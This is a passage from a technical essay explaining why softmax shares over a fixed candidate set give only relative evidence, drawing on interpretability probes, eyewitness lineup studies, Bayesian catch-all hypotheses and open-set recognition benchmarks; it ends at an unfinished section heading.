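# Relative and absolute evidence in explanations scored over a chosen set of candidates

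## What separates relative from absolute evidence in an explanation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many interpretability tools use a candidate set, which is a fixed list of concepts, labels or words that a researcher chooses in advance. The tool scores each candidate against the network's internal state, and the top scorer becomes the explanation. People use these scores to judge both which candidate fits best and whether any candidate fits at all. A tool that can only show which candidate fits best will often produce a score that also looks like evidence that the candidate fits.

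### From activations to scores

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between the words going in and the words coming out. More exactly, an activation is the list computed at one layer (one of the network's stacked processing stages) and one position in the text. It can have thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has a readable meaning by itself.

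Researchers therefore treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space. A concept vector is a direction they take to represent a concept. To score an activation against it, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. A large positive sum means the activation lies far along the direction. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which applies the method to environmental, social and governance themes, states that the method assumes the concept exists in the activations as a direction that researchers can read off. The calculation produces a score even if that assumption is false.

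To find a probe's direction, researchers collect activations from labelled examples and fit a small classifier to them, leaving the network itself unchanged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the linear version to Alain and Bengio in 2016. The linear probe in that paper scores every position in a text with one learned list of weights and averages the results.

Whether evidence is relative or absolute depends largely on what the training examples represent. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains its probes to predict whether a concept is present or absent, so the negative examples are cases without it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead uses the difference between a model's average activations in test contexts and in ordinary deployment contexts as the probe's direction. That direction contrasts those two states and is computed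 without texts that belong to neither.

The raw score for a candidate is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Two standard functions turn logits into something that resembles a probability:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

softmax share of candidate i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

The sigmoid converts each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1, and a logit of zero gives 0.5. The softmax normalizes the whole set of logits, meaning it rescales them against each other. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one.

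### Three concepts and a soup recipe

A scorer with three candidate concepts, law, medicine and sport, might give a court ruling logits of 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76, so the softmax correctly gives law the largest share, 0.84, with 0.11 for medicine and 0.04 for sport.

If the input is instead a recipe for lentil soup, none of the concepts applies, and the logits are −8, −10 and −11. The exponentials are tiny (0.000335, 0.000045 and 0.000017), but the softmax divides each by their sum, which is also tiny, so the shares are again 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

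| Input | Score | Law | Medicine | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | Logit | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| | Softmax | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| | Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Soup recipe | Logit | −8 | −10 | −11 |
| | Softmax | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| | Sigmoid | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

Each logit for the recipe is exactly ten below the matching logit for the ruling. The softmax probabilities are the same for both, because a shift common to all candidates cancels in the division. The sigmoid scores each candidate separately, so its value for law falls from 0.88 for the ruling to 0.0003 for the recipe.

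Relative evidence is how much better one candidate fits than the others in the set. Law scores two logits higher than medicine on both texts, so its share is about 7.4 times as large in each. Absolute evidence is how well a candidate fits compared with its absence, regardless of what else is in the set. A logit from a well-calibrated yes-or-no scorer measures this directly as the logarithm of the odds. For law, a logit of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 that the text concerns law, and −8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1 that it doesn't.

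One way to tell relative from absolute evidence is to change the candidate set and see which scores change. If we add cookery as a fourth concept and its logit on the recipe is 3, law's softmax share on the recipe falls from 0.84 to under 0.0001. Law's sigmoid score stays at 0.0003, because the match between the recipe and law hasn't changed.

The sigmoid's output can be read this way only if the scorer was trained on yes-or-no examples, in this case law versus everything that isn't law. Applying a sigmoid to the logits of a softmax-trained classifier gives scores that look right but have little support from the training, because the softmax loss never penalized logits for all being too high or too low by the same amount.

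Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, make the same distinction for image classifiers. They describe softmax confidence as a relative score over the known labels. Because the shares must sum to one, the classifier has to distribute them even when no label is an adequate match. Their method computes both an absolute quantity, the distance from a new image to the nearest training images of the proposed class, and a relative one, the ratio of that distance to the corresponding distance for the closest rival class. A ratio of one half can come from distances of 1 and 2 or from distances of 50 and 100, and in the second case the image is far from both classes.

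### Where relative scores turn up

The most familiar relative score is a softmax over a list of concepts. Another is a ranking, which keeps the order of the labels or words but, unlike a softmax, discards the size of the gaps between them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, scores the evidence for "yellow" at one spot in an image as the fraction of rival colour words, such as "red" and "blue", that rank below the best-placed word for yellow. The paper calls this "relative visual evidence". If "yellow" ranked 20,000th in the model's vocabulary at that spot and every rival colour ranked lower, it would still score a perfect 1.

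The remaining common form is the two-sided probe, which uses one number to score two opposites, such as testing and deployment. Any evidence for testing therefore counts against deployment. These probes often end in a sigmoid, which can make the score look absolute, but a softmax over two candidates equals a sigmoid of the difference between their logits. Whether the score is absolute depends on the probe's negative examples. A testing score is relative if the negatives are all deployment text, and absolute if they cover "not testing" in general, which includes plenty of text that is neither testing nor deployment.

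When the user of any of these tools takes the top-scoring candidate, the readout is a forced choice, meaning that "none" is not a possible answer. An out-of-set input is one that no candidate applies to, like the soup recipe.

### The lineup without the culprit

The terms "relative judgment" and "absolute judgment" come from research on eyewitnesses. In a police lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, trace "relative judgment" to the psychologist Gary Wells, who used it in 1984 for witnesses who seem to choose whichever member of the lineup most resembles their memory of the culprit. A witness who makes an absolute judgment compares each face with memory and accepts it only if the match is above some threshold. The difference matters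 because somebody in the lineup always looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't in it, as Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) explain in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*.

Wells published a test of this in 1993. Two hundred people witnessed a staged crime. Some then saw a six-person lineup that included the culprit, and the others saw the same lineup with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced. The experimenters told everyone that the culprit might or might not be in the lineup.

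| Lineup member chosen | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 13% | 38% |
| 3 (the culprit) | 54% | – |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% |
| 6 | 3% | 5% |
| No choice | 21% | 32% |

If the 54% who picked the culprit had recognized him, people like them should have chosen nobody once he was gone, and the "no choice" figure should have risen to about 75%, but it reached only 32%. Most of the choices that had gone to the culprit went to other people instead, above all to number 2, whose share nearly tripled.

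Who else is in the lineup also affects witnesses' confidence. In another 1993 experiment that Wells and colleagues describe, witnesses who picked an innocent suspect were more confident when nobody else in the lineup fitted the culprit's description. Weak alternatives inflate a candidate's softmax share in a similar way.

Psychologists have since disputed what the removal experiment proves. In *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) point to a computer model of witnesses called WITNESS. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* explains that WITNESS can combine an absolute rule, based on the strength of the best match, with a relative rule, based on its lead over the next-best. Clark and Gronlund ran it with only the absolute rule and still came close to Wells's figures. Under that rule, choices can shift without the witness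 comparing faces. Suppose that both the culprit and number 2 exceed a witness's threshold. The witness picks the culprit, as the stronger match, when he is there and number 2 when he isn't.

The practical advice from the theory has fared worse. Reformers recommended sequential lineups, which show one face at a time so that the witness can't easily compare. Early studies found that these lineups produced a higher ratio of correct to false identifications, but that ratio depends on witnesses' willingness to choose as well as their ability to tell guilty from innocent. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) reviews studies that separate the two and finds a small but consistent advantage for showing all the faces together. One proposed reason, which McAdoo and Gronlund describe, is that seeing the faces side by side shows witnesses which features, such as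 brown hair, all the faces share and therefore can't help to pick anyone out.

The lineup illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how witnesses think. The softmax case isn't open to the same dispute, because the formula is known and the cancellation is arithmetic. The WITNESS result also shows that an absolute score needs a sensible threshold before it can rule anything out, since a witness with a purely absolute rule and a lenient threshold also picks innocent people from a lineup without the culprit.

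### Two errors

For the soup recipe, the softmax scorer gives law a share of 0.84, a confident answer even though none of the candidates is present. The output also omits cookery, the recipe's subject, because nobody put it on the list. Good yes-or-no scores would prevent the confident answer, but three scores near zero would show only that law, medicine and sport are absent, not what is there instead. The same omission can occur when a candidate is present. A court ruling on a dispute over a stolen soup recipe could correctly score 0.88 for law, and the output still wouldn't show that the ruling also involves cookery.

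## What does normalization discard, in mathematical terms?

The court ruling and the soup recipe got identical softmax shares because a shift common to all the logits cancels. For any constant c and any number K of candidates, the proof takes one line:

e^(z_i + c) / (e^(z_1 + c) + … + e^(z_K + c)) = e^c · e^(z_i) / (e^c · (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) presents the same steps and counts the loss as at most one degree of freedom. The constant can also differ between inputs, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes, so the shares do not show how the overall level changes from one input to another.

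K logits therefore go in and K − 1 independent numbers come out. The survivors are the gaps, because log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j. From the shares alone, anyone can work out that law leads medicine by 2 and medicine leads sport by 1. The level is gone, and a convenient measure of it is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

L = log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Since log p_i = z_i − L, the shares and L together determine every logit exactly. L is 2.17 for the ruling's logits (2, 0, −1) and −7.83 for the recipe's (−8, −10, −11). It is at least the top logit and at most log K above it (1.10 for three candidates), so it roughly tracks the best candidate's score. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses L, which normalization discards, to measure how probable the input itself is, and the detectors in the next section build on the same idea.

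Whether L means anything depends on the training. *The Z-loss* (2016) notes that the gradients of the usual softmax loss with respect to the logits sum to zero. If a linear classifier's weights all start at zero and it is trained by plain gradient descent, each weight update therefore sums to zero across the labels, and so do the logits on every input, including the soup text. With the same gaps between logits as in the example, this classifier would give both texts the logits 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. The softmax has no level to discard here. Dot products with separately built concept vectors do have a level, which the softmax removes.

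### Scale and length

If the top candidate's logit is 3 higher than one of the other candidates' and 4 higher than the other's, its share is 1 / (1 + e^−3 + e^−4) = 0.94, whether the logits are (5, 2, 1) or (−20, −23, −24).

Multiplying the logits, unlike shifting them, changes the shares. Doubling the ruling's logits to (4, 0, −2) raises law's share from 0.84 to 0.98, and halving them lowers it to 0.63. Doubling the recipe's logits to (−16, −20, −22) also raises law's share to 0.98, even though every concept now fits worse. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides all the logits by one fitted number, rescales the gaps between them but can't recover their overall level.

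With a dot-product scorer, a longer activation has the same effect, because doubling every entry doubles every logit. One remedy is to rescale each activation to length one before scoring it, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the concept vectors also have length one, each score is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept vector.

Cosine similarity also discards the activation's length. Suppose one activation has length 10 and extends 6 units along the law direction, while another has length 0.1 and extends 0.06 units. Both have a cosine of 0.6 with law, although the second may be little more than noise. Dividing by length also makes the law score depend on unrelated content. If the first activation keeps its 6 units of law but other content increases its length to 20, its cosine falls to 0.3. The squared cosines along a complete set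 of perpendicular directions always sum to one, much as softmax shares do.

Cosines keep some absolute information, since an activation that points away from every candidate gets low values for all of them. A softmax applied afterwards can remove this information too. Cosines can differ by at most 2, so a designer who wants one candidate to get most of the total share has to scale them up before the softmax. For example, cosines of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 describe an activation almost at right angles to all three concepts, but multiplying them by 100 gives logits of 5, 2 and 1, and the top share is 0.94 again.

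### Adding and removing candidates

The ratio of two shares is e^(z_i − z_j), which contains no third candidate. Changing the list therefore changes the shares but leaves the ratios among the remaining candidates alone. For the court ruling, with "crime" as a possible fourth concept whose logit is also 2:

| Candidate set | Law | Medicine | Sport | Crime | Law ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
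| Original three | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | – | 7.4 |
| Crime added | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 7.4 |
| Sport removed | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | – | 7.4 |
| Law removed | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | – |

Adding a concept that overlaps with law nearly halves law's share, although the ruling is no less about law. Removing law raises medicine's share from 0.11 to 0.73. Both results assume that the other logits stay fixed. Retraining a classifier with a new label can change those logits, and then the ratios change too.

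### The same loss in Bayes's theorem

Bayes's theorem is a rule for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses after seeing evidence. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Its posterior, the revised probability, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses.

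This normalization is a softmax. If each logit is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, the shares are the posteriors and L is the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' theorem. Wesley Salmon calls this denominator the expectedness of the evidence in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*. L, which normalization discards, therefore measures how well the set of hypotheses as a whole predicted what happened.

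The division is legitimate only if the list is complete. In remarks from 1962, reprinted in Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that probabilities sum to one only when they cover every possibility, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. A posterior over a closed list is therefore conditional on the list containing the answer. To remove the condition, one multiplies by the probability that it does:

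P(H given the evidence) = P(H given the evidence and the list) × P(the list contains the answer, given the evidence)

The second factor can be very small. Suppose two hypotheses have likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.001 and equal priors, and we then add "something else" as a third, with a prior of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior (closed list) | Posterior | Prior (open list) | Posterior |
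|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.05 | 2.2% |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Something else | 0.05 | – | – | 0.9 | 97.7% |

The first hypothesis falls from 95% to about 2%, yet it is still 20 times as probable as the second.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if a restaurant takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The likelihoods are 10^−10 and 0.00032, so with equal priors she is more than 99.9999% sure that the restaurant isn't taking the precautions. Then she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, the probability that the restaurant isn't taking the precautions drops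 to about 0.03%, though this is still over three million times the probability that it is.

She had a clue before she thought of the strips, because five positives were very improbable under both of her original hypotheses and other results would have been much less surprising. A careless kitchen, for example, had a 33% chance of producing no positives at all. The comparison with other results is necessary because any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses is improbable, even for a fair coin. An absolute score needs a similar reference point, because −7.83 is low only relative to the values of L that a scorer usually gives when one of its concepts applies.

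### Reporting only the comparison

One response is to report likelihood ratios instead of posteriors. The law of likelihood, championed by the statistician Richard Royall, holds that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. In the example, adding "something else" to the list leaves the ratio at 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists as thinking that statisticians should deal only with such comparisons, and only where the likelihoods are objective.

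Royall accepted this consequence, and *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) quotes his view that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis". The post objects that a purely comparative report isn't much use, because learning that one hypothesis is less likely than another provides no evidence for or against either. The objection applies to a concept scorer, since knowing that law fits the soup recipe 7.4 times as well as medicine does doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether the recipe is about law. The law of likelihood still fairly describes what a set of shares can support, except that a classifier's share ratio is a ratio of posteriors, so it also reflects how common each label was in training.

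### Confident choices among wrong hypotheses

A ratio can be enormous even when both hypotheses are wrong. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) consider a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses about it, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. If 1,000 tosses give 510 heads, the surplus is 20, the odds are about 3,300 to 1, and the 60% hypothesis gets a posterior of 99.97%. Yet the omitted hypothesis that the coin is fair fits those tosses nearly 13 million times as well as the 60% hypothesis.

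More data makes this false confidence worse. The typical surplus of heads or tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 32 in a thousand to 1,000 in a million. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior falls between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets of a thousand tosses, but in only 0.9% of datasets of a million. In the limit, each false hypothesis gets a posterior of 100% half the time. Extra tosses widen the gap between the two "logits" while both fall further below that of the true hypothesis. A tool that adds up concept logits over every word of a long text could turn a slight lean into high confidence in the same way.

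Yang and Zhu acknowledge the defence that the posterior is correct given the list, and that the "user error" lies in leaving out the truth. But they also find that the posterior can strongly favour the hypothesis further from the truth. If the choice is between 42% and 60%, the 42% hypothesis must win given enough tosses, yet in 14.8% of datasets of a thousand tosses the 60% hypothesis gets a posterior above 99%. This happens only when the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. If the choice is between 40% and 42%, which err in the same direction, the 42% hypothesis wins without such reversals.

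Yang and Zhu studied this problem because biologists who infer evolutionary trees from DNA often get posterior probabilities near 100%, sometimes for trees that contradict each other. In one of their simulations, which used sequences of 10,000 sites and a slightly wrong statistical model of DNA change, a wrong tree received a posterior probability above 99% in 16.6% of the datasets.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in published work. A well-known macroeconomic study had compared nine versions of a model and given one of them a posterior of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, some version passed 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but it varied among five different versions. For linear regression, they show mathematically that the log of the ratio between two models varies more from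 sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have a lot of flexibility they don't share, and when they understate the noise in the data. They warn in particular against a small set of widely separated models. Law, medicine and sport are also such a set, though the regression result doesn't automatically apply to concept scores.

Adding more candidates doesn't always solve the problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Grünwald and Langford for classification with infinitely many candidates. They showed that the posterior can keep most of its weight on bad candidates forever, shifting among them as data arrive.

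### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers discuss the same gap in debates about inference to the best explanation, the rule of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that the available hypotheses might all be false, making the winner only "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) spells out the rule's unstated premise that no unconsidered explanation is as good as the best available one.

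Requiring the winner to be reasonably plausible as well isn't enough, as *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) shows with an example. Someone wakes to a filthy kitchen, is angry with one of two flatmates, and thinks only of that one. The accusation is plausible, since any flatmate sometimes makes a mess, and it wins because it has no rival. A minimum score would reject the soup recipe's −8 for law, but it would accept a wrong concept that fits moderately well when the right one is missing from the list.

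Peter Lipton tried to turn comparison into absolute evaluation by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén objects using the example of a ransacked house. "Someone broke in" explains the broken lock and missing valuables, so it automatically beats "nobody broke in", which explains nothing. Any other hypothesis that explained the scene would beat its negation in the same way. Lipton also suggested making the comparison indirectly, by ranking a more specific version of the hypothesis, such as a break-in at a stated time, above the negation. Dellsén answers that this still requires a comparison with the same empty negation. A yes-or-no scorer for a concept such as law avoids this problem because its training examples of "not law" give the negation some content.

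Jonah Schupbach argues instead that a form of inference should preserve the quality of what goes into it, so a poor list is not a flaw in the inference itself. Dellsén rejects this defence too. It is a fair defence of the softmax formula, which correctly ranks law above medicine even for soup, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know whether the list is poor. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that comparison with rivals is what justifies belief in an explanation, which amounts to asking for absolute evidence.

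Davey proposes changing the rule so that the winner must be the best of all the explanations easily available to the person, and the person must justifiably believe that it is. The available explanations include those the person would find by thinking more calmly, reading a textbook or asking a physicist friend. This is a sensible standard for a concept scorer, and a list that omitted cookery would fail it if recipes were likely to come up. The standard is much harder to meet when the missing candidate is a network state that nobody has described yet.

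### What "something else" needs

The philosopher Abner Shimony used the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that every listed hypothesis is false. Adding it makes any list complete, but Bayes's theorem then requires a prior and a likelihood for it. Shimony recommended a fairly high prior, because experience shows that scientists often haven't yet thought of the right theory.

The likelihood is harder. It is an average over everything that the catch-all contains:

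P(evidence given something else) = sum over every unlisted H of P(H given something else) × P(evidence given H)

Calculating the catch-all's likelihood would require a list of the hypotheses it covers, and the catch-all was needed because that list was missing. Salmon gives the example of a doctor who knows from long experience that a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with a particular disease. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "some unknown disease" as a catch-all, and the doctor has no such record for that. The result depends heavily on the missing likelihood. In the earlier example, with the catch-all's prior still at 0.9, lowering its likelihood from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the first hypothesis's probability from 2% to 51%, and lowering it to 0.0001 raises that probability to 88%.

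Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of this probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both the prior and the likelihood as unknown symbols, which cancel out of any ratio between listed hypotheses but remain in every posterior. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that such difficulties are no reason to give up catch-alls. Even if that is right, someone still has to choose values for the catch-all's prior and likelihood.

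In a softmax, the simplest catch-all is an extra candidate, "none", with a fixed logit. At a logit of 0, its share is 1 / (1 + e^L), where L is the lost level, so "none" gets 0.10 for the court ruling and 0.9996 for the soup recipe. At a logit of −9, "none" gets only 0.24 for the recipe and law gets 0.64. Using a fixed logit assumes that "something else" accounts equally well for every input, which is a strong assumption. It also doesn't help with the zero-sum classifier described earlier, which gives the ruling and the recipe the same logits, so "none" would get the same share for both.

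## How do fixed-label classifiers treat inputs that fit none of their labels?

Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that must label inputs from the classes they learned in training and reject everything else as "unknown". Researchers usually hold back some classes during training and add them during testing, so they know which inputs are out of set. Nobody has such a record for the concepts in a language model's activations, so image classifiers are the best place to measure how often a relative score is mistaken for an absolute one.

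An unusual input can still fit one of a classifier's labels. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a dog in a raincoat, which still has a correct label, with a fox shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". The fox is a "near" unknown because it resembles a known class. A close-up of cracked mud would be a "far" one.

### Early attempts

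A linear classifier splits the space of inputs with a flat boundary and gives every input on the same side the same label, however far it lies from any training example. In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the class covers a slab instead of half the space. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) treats this machine as the start of the field.

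Bendale and Boult brought the idea to neural networks with OpenMax, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). They argued that the probabilities of the known classes shouldn't have to sum to one when unknown classes can turn up. OpenMax measures how far an input lies from the typical activations of its top-scoring classes, shrinks those classes' logits if the distance is extreme, and gives the amount removed to an extra "unknown" candidate. If the logits are 8, 3 and 1, and the input is so far from the first class that OpenMax keeps only a quarter of that class's logit, the first logit drops to 2 and "unknown" gets the other 6. The softmax then gives "unknown" a share of 0.93. The logit for "unknown" depends on the input, unlike that of a "none" candidate with a fixed logit. Because the last step is still a softmax, the second class's share also rises, from 0.007 to 0.05, although the input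 fits that class no better than before.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the standard baseline, which rejects an input if its largest softmax share is below a threshold. They knew that a network rarely spreads its shares evenly across the classes for an unfamiliar input, and claimed only that the top share tends to be lower for out-of-set inputs and mistakes than for correct answers. That difference is enough to rank inputs, but no particular share shows that a class fits.

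Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that the tendency does not hold far from the training data. A ReLU network, which replaces negative numbers inside it with zero, divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. If an input moves steadily in one direction, it eventually stays in a single region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top two logits then almost always grows in proportion to the distance, and the top share approaches one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that images can't push the confidence arbitrarily high, because pixels have a limited range. Hein and colleagues also devised a training method that enforces low confidence far from the data, and it worked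 well on images.

Removing the softmax doesn't fix this. If the winning logit rises along the way, so does the overall level of the logits, and the input looks more and more like a known one.

### How the detectors work

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and compare it with a threshold. Maximum softmax uses the largest share and maximum logit the largest raw score. Energy is the negative of the log-sum-exp that normalization discards, so known inputs should have low energy. A fourth method gives each class its own sigmoid and takes the highest. For the court ruling and the soup recipe, the four scores are:

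| Score | Court ruling | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | −8 |
| Energy | −2.17 | 7.83 |
| Highest sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Every score except maximum softmax separates the two texts, but only because the recipe's logits were all low. A real input that fits none of the labels won't necessarily have low logits.

Other detectors use the activation from which the network computes the logits. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the new activation's average distance to the closest training activations (Bhatti and colleagues use five). Mahalanobis detectors measure its distance to the closest class centre, giving more weight to directions in which the training activations vary little. Residual detectors find the main directions in which the training activations vary, subtract the part of the new activation that lies along them, and measure the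 length of what is left.

Distances and residuals in activation space can disagree with the logits. Suppose a classifier of cars and trucks gives an activation (a, b) a logit of a for "car" and −a for "truck". The training cars all lie close to (5, 0) and the trucks close to (−5, 0). A photograph of a dog has the activation (9, 12), so its "car" logit is 9, while real cars get about 5. The softmax gives "car" more than 0.99 for both the dog and the cars, and the dog looks more like a known input than the cars do by maximum logit, energy or sigmoid. Yet its activation is 12.6 units from the centre of the car class, and its residual, the distance from the line through the training vehicles, is 12.

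Developers often have no examples of unknown inputs to use when setting the threshold. *Face-trace* (2026), a system that traces synthetic faces to the image generator that made them, sets its energy threshold so that it rejects 5% of faces from known generators. That rate doesn't show how many faces from unknown generators the system accepts. Some methods instead make an assumption about the unknowns. The Extreme Value Machine, for example, assumes that the arrangement of the known classes indicates where unknowns will fall, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) warns that it may fail when the unknowns are arranged differently from the known classes.

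Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random unknown input as less familiar than a random known one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means the detector more often ranks the known input as less familiar.

### Confident mistakes about birds and aircraft

Chen and colleagues studied images that a classifier labels with high confidence even though they belong to none of its known classes. They used 200 bird species and 100 aircraft variants, treating half of each as known and half as unknown, and a larger set with 500 known ImageNet classes and 49,000 images from similar unknown classes. A pretrained network, DINOv2, turned each image into an activation, and they trained only a linear classifier on top. Among the unknown images whose top softmax share was at least 0.9, they measured the percentage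 that the detector accepted as known.

Averages conceal these errors. With a softmax threshold, 16.3% of all unknown birds got through, but 44.2% of the confidently labelled ones did.

On aircraft, better features went with more of these errors. With the older network ResNet50, the classifier correctly labelled and accepted only 10.1% of known aircraft, compared with 49.5% with DINOv2. But its acceptance of confident unknowns also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9% using softmax confidence and from 92.8% to 98.2% using energy. The comparison is rough, because each network has its own threshold and its own group of confident unknowns, and ResNet50 could hardly do the task. Still, the stronger network didn't remove the problem.

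The 98.2% for energy comes from a default threshold, so it is not by itself a reason to keep the softmax. At their default thresholds, energy rejected 22.1% of known aircraft and softmax rejected 47.5%, so energy accepted more of both the known and the unknown images. A fair comparison requires every detector to reject the same share of known images. Chen and colleagues did this by matching the other detectors to the rejection rate of their own method.

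Their method takes the classifier's top class as a candidate and runs four checks on whether that class's training images support it. Two of them, described earlier, are the distance to the class's nearest training images (with a separate limit for each class) and the ratio of that distance to the closest rival's. The other two measure what share of the image's nearest neighbours belong to the class, and how much closer the image is to the class's centre than to the nearest rival centre. Like the ratio, both compare the class with its rivals, so only the distance is absolute evidence. Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the risk is 1 minus the lowest strength. Strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 give a risk of 0.9, whereas averaging them would give 0.375 and might lead the method to accept the image. The method then takes a weighted average of this risk and a residual score. A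 fixed rule that uses only known images sets the weight of the class checks, which is 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for ImageNet.

The table shows the percentage of confident unknowns accepted and, in brackets, the percentage of known images rejected. ViM is an existing detector that combines the logits with a residual.

| Images and threshold | Softmax | Energy | ViM | Class-by-class test |
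|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, default | 44.2 (23.8) | 62.2 (14.5) | 25.8 (39.1) | 19.8 (41.1) |
| Birds, matched | 26.1 (41.1) | 33.3 (41.1) | 24.6 (41.1) | 19.8 (41.1) |
| Aircraft, default | 86.9 (47.5) | 98.2 (22.1) | 2.9 (83.7) | 7.1 (69.8) |
| Aircraft, matched | 32.6 (69.8) | 46.6 (69.8) | 9.7 (69.8) | 7.1 (69.8) |
| ImageNet, default | 76.3 (26.3) | 57.7 (16.4) | 52.5 (13.0) | 33.6 (23.8) |
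| ImageNet, matched | 84.7 (23.8) | 44.1 (23.8) | 36.0 (23.8) | 33.6 (23.8) |

At matched thresholds, energy still does worse than softmax on birds and aircraft, but it does far better on ImageNet. Matching narrows the gap on birds from 18 percentage points to 7 but widens it on aircraft from 11 to 14. Neither score is better in general, even though the measure disadvantages softmax by design. It counts only images with a share of at least 0.9, so any softmax threshold at or below 0.9 would accept all of them.

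The class-by-class test has the lowest figure in every matched row, but it rejects 69.8% of the aircraft it should accept, and only 27.0% of known aircraft are both accepted and correctly labelled. Those rates would be unacceptable in most applications. At the matched threshold, ViM also accepts slightly fewer unknown aircraft overall (7.8% against 8.8%).

The class checks may also contribute less to the method's performance than the paper's framing suggests. At the same rejection rates, a residual score alone accepts 7.0% of confident unknowns on aircraft and 32.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the full method or slightly better. On birds it accepts 33.8%, against 19.8% for the full method, so the class checks clearly help there. The paper also reports that the full method beats the residual score alone on aircraft over a range of other thresholds. The distance check isn't enough by itself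 either. On aircraft it accepts 53.7% of confident unknowns, though at a much more lenient setting that rejects only 17.1% of known images.

All these unknown inputs are similar to the known classes. When Chen and colleagues tested the bird and aircraft versions of their detector on photographs of textures, neither version accepted any.

### Where energy and sigmoid outputs help

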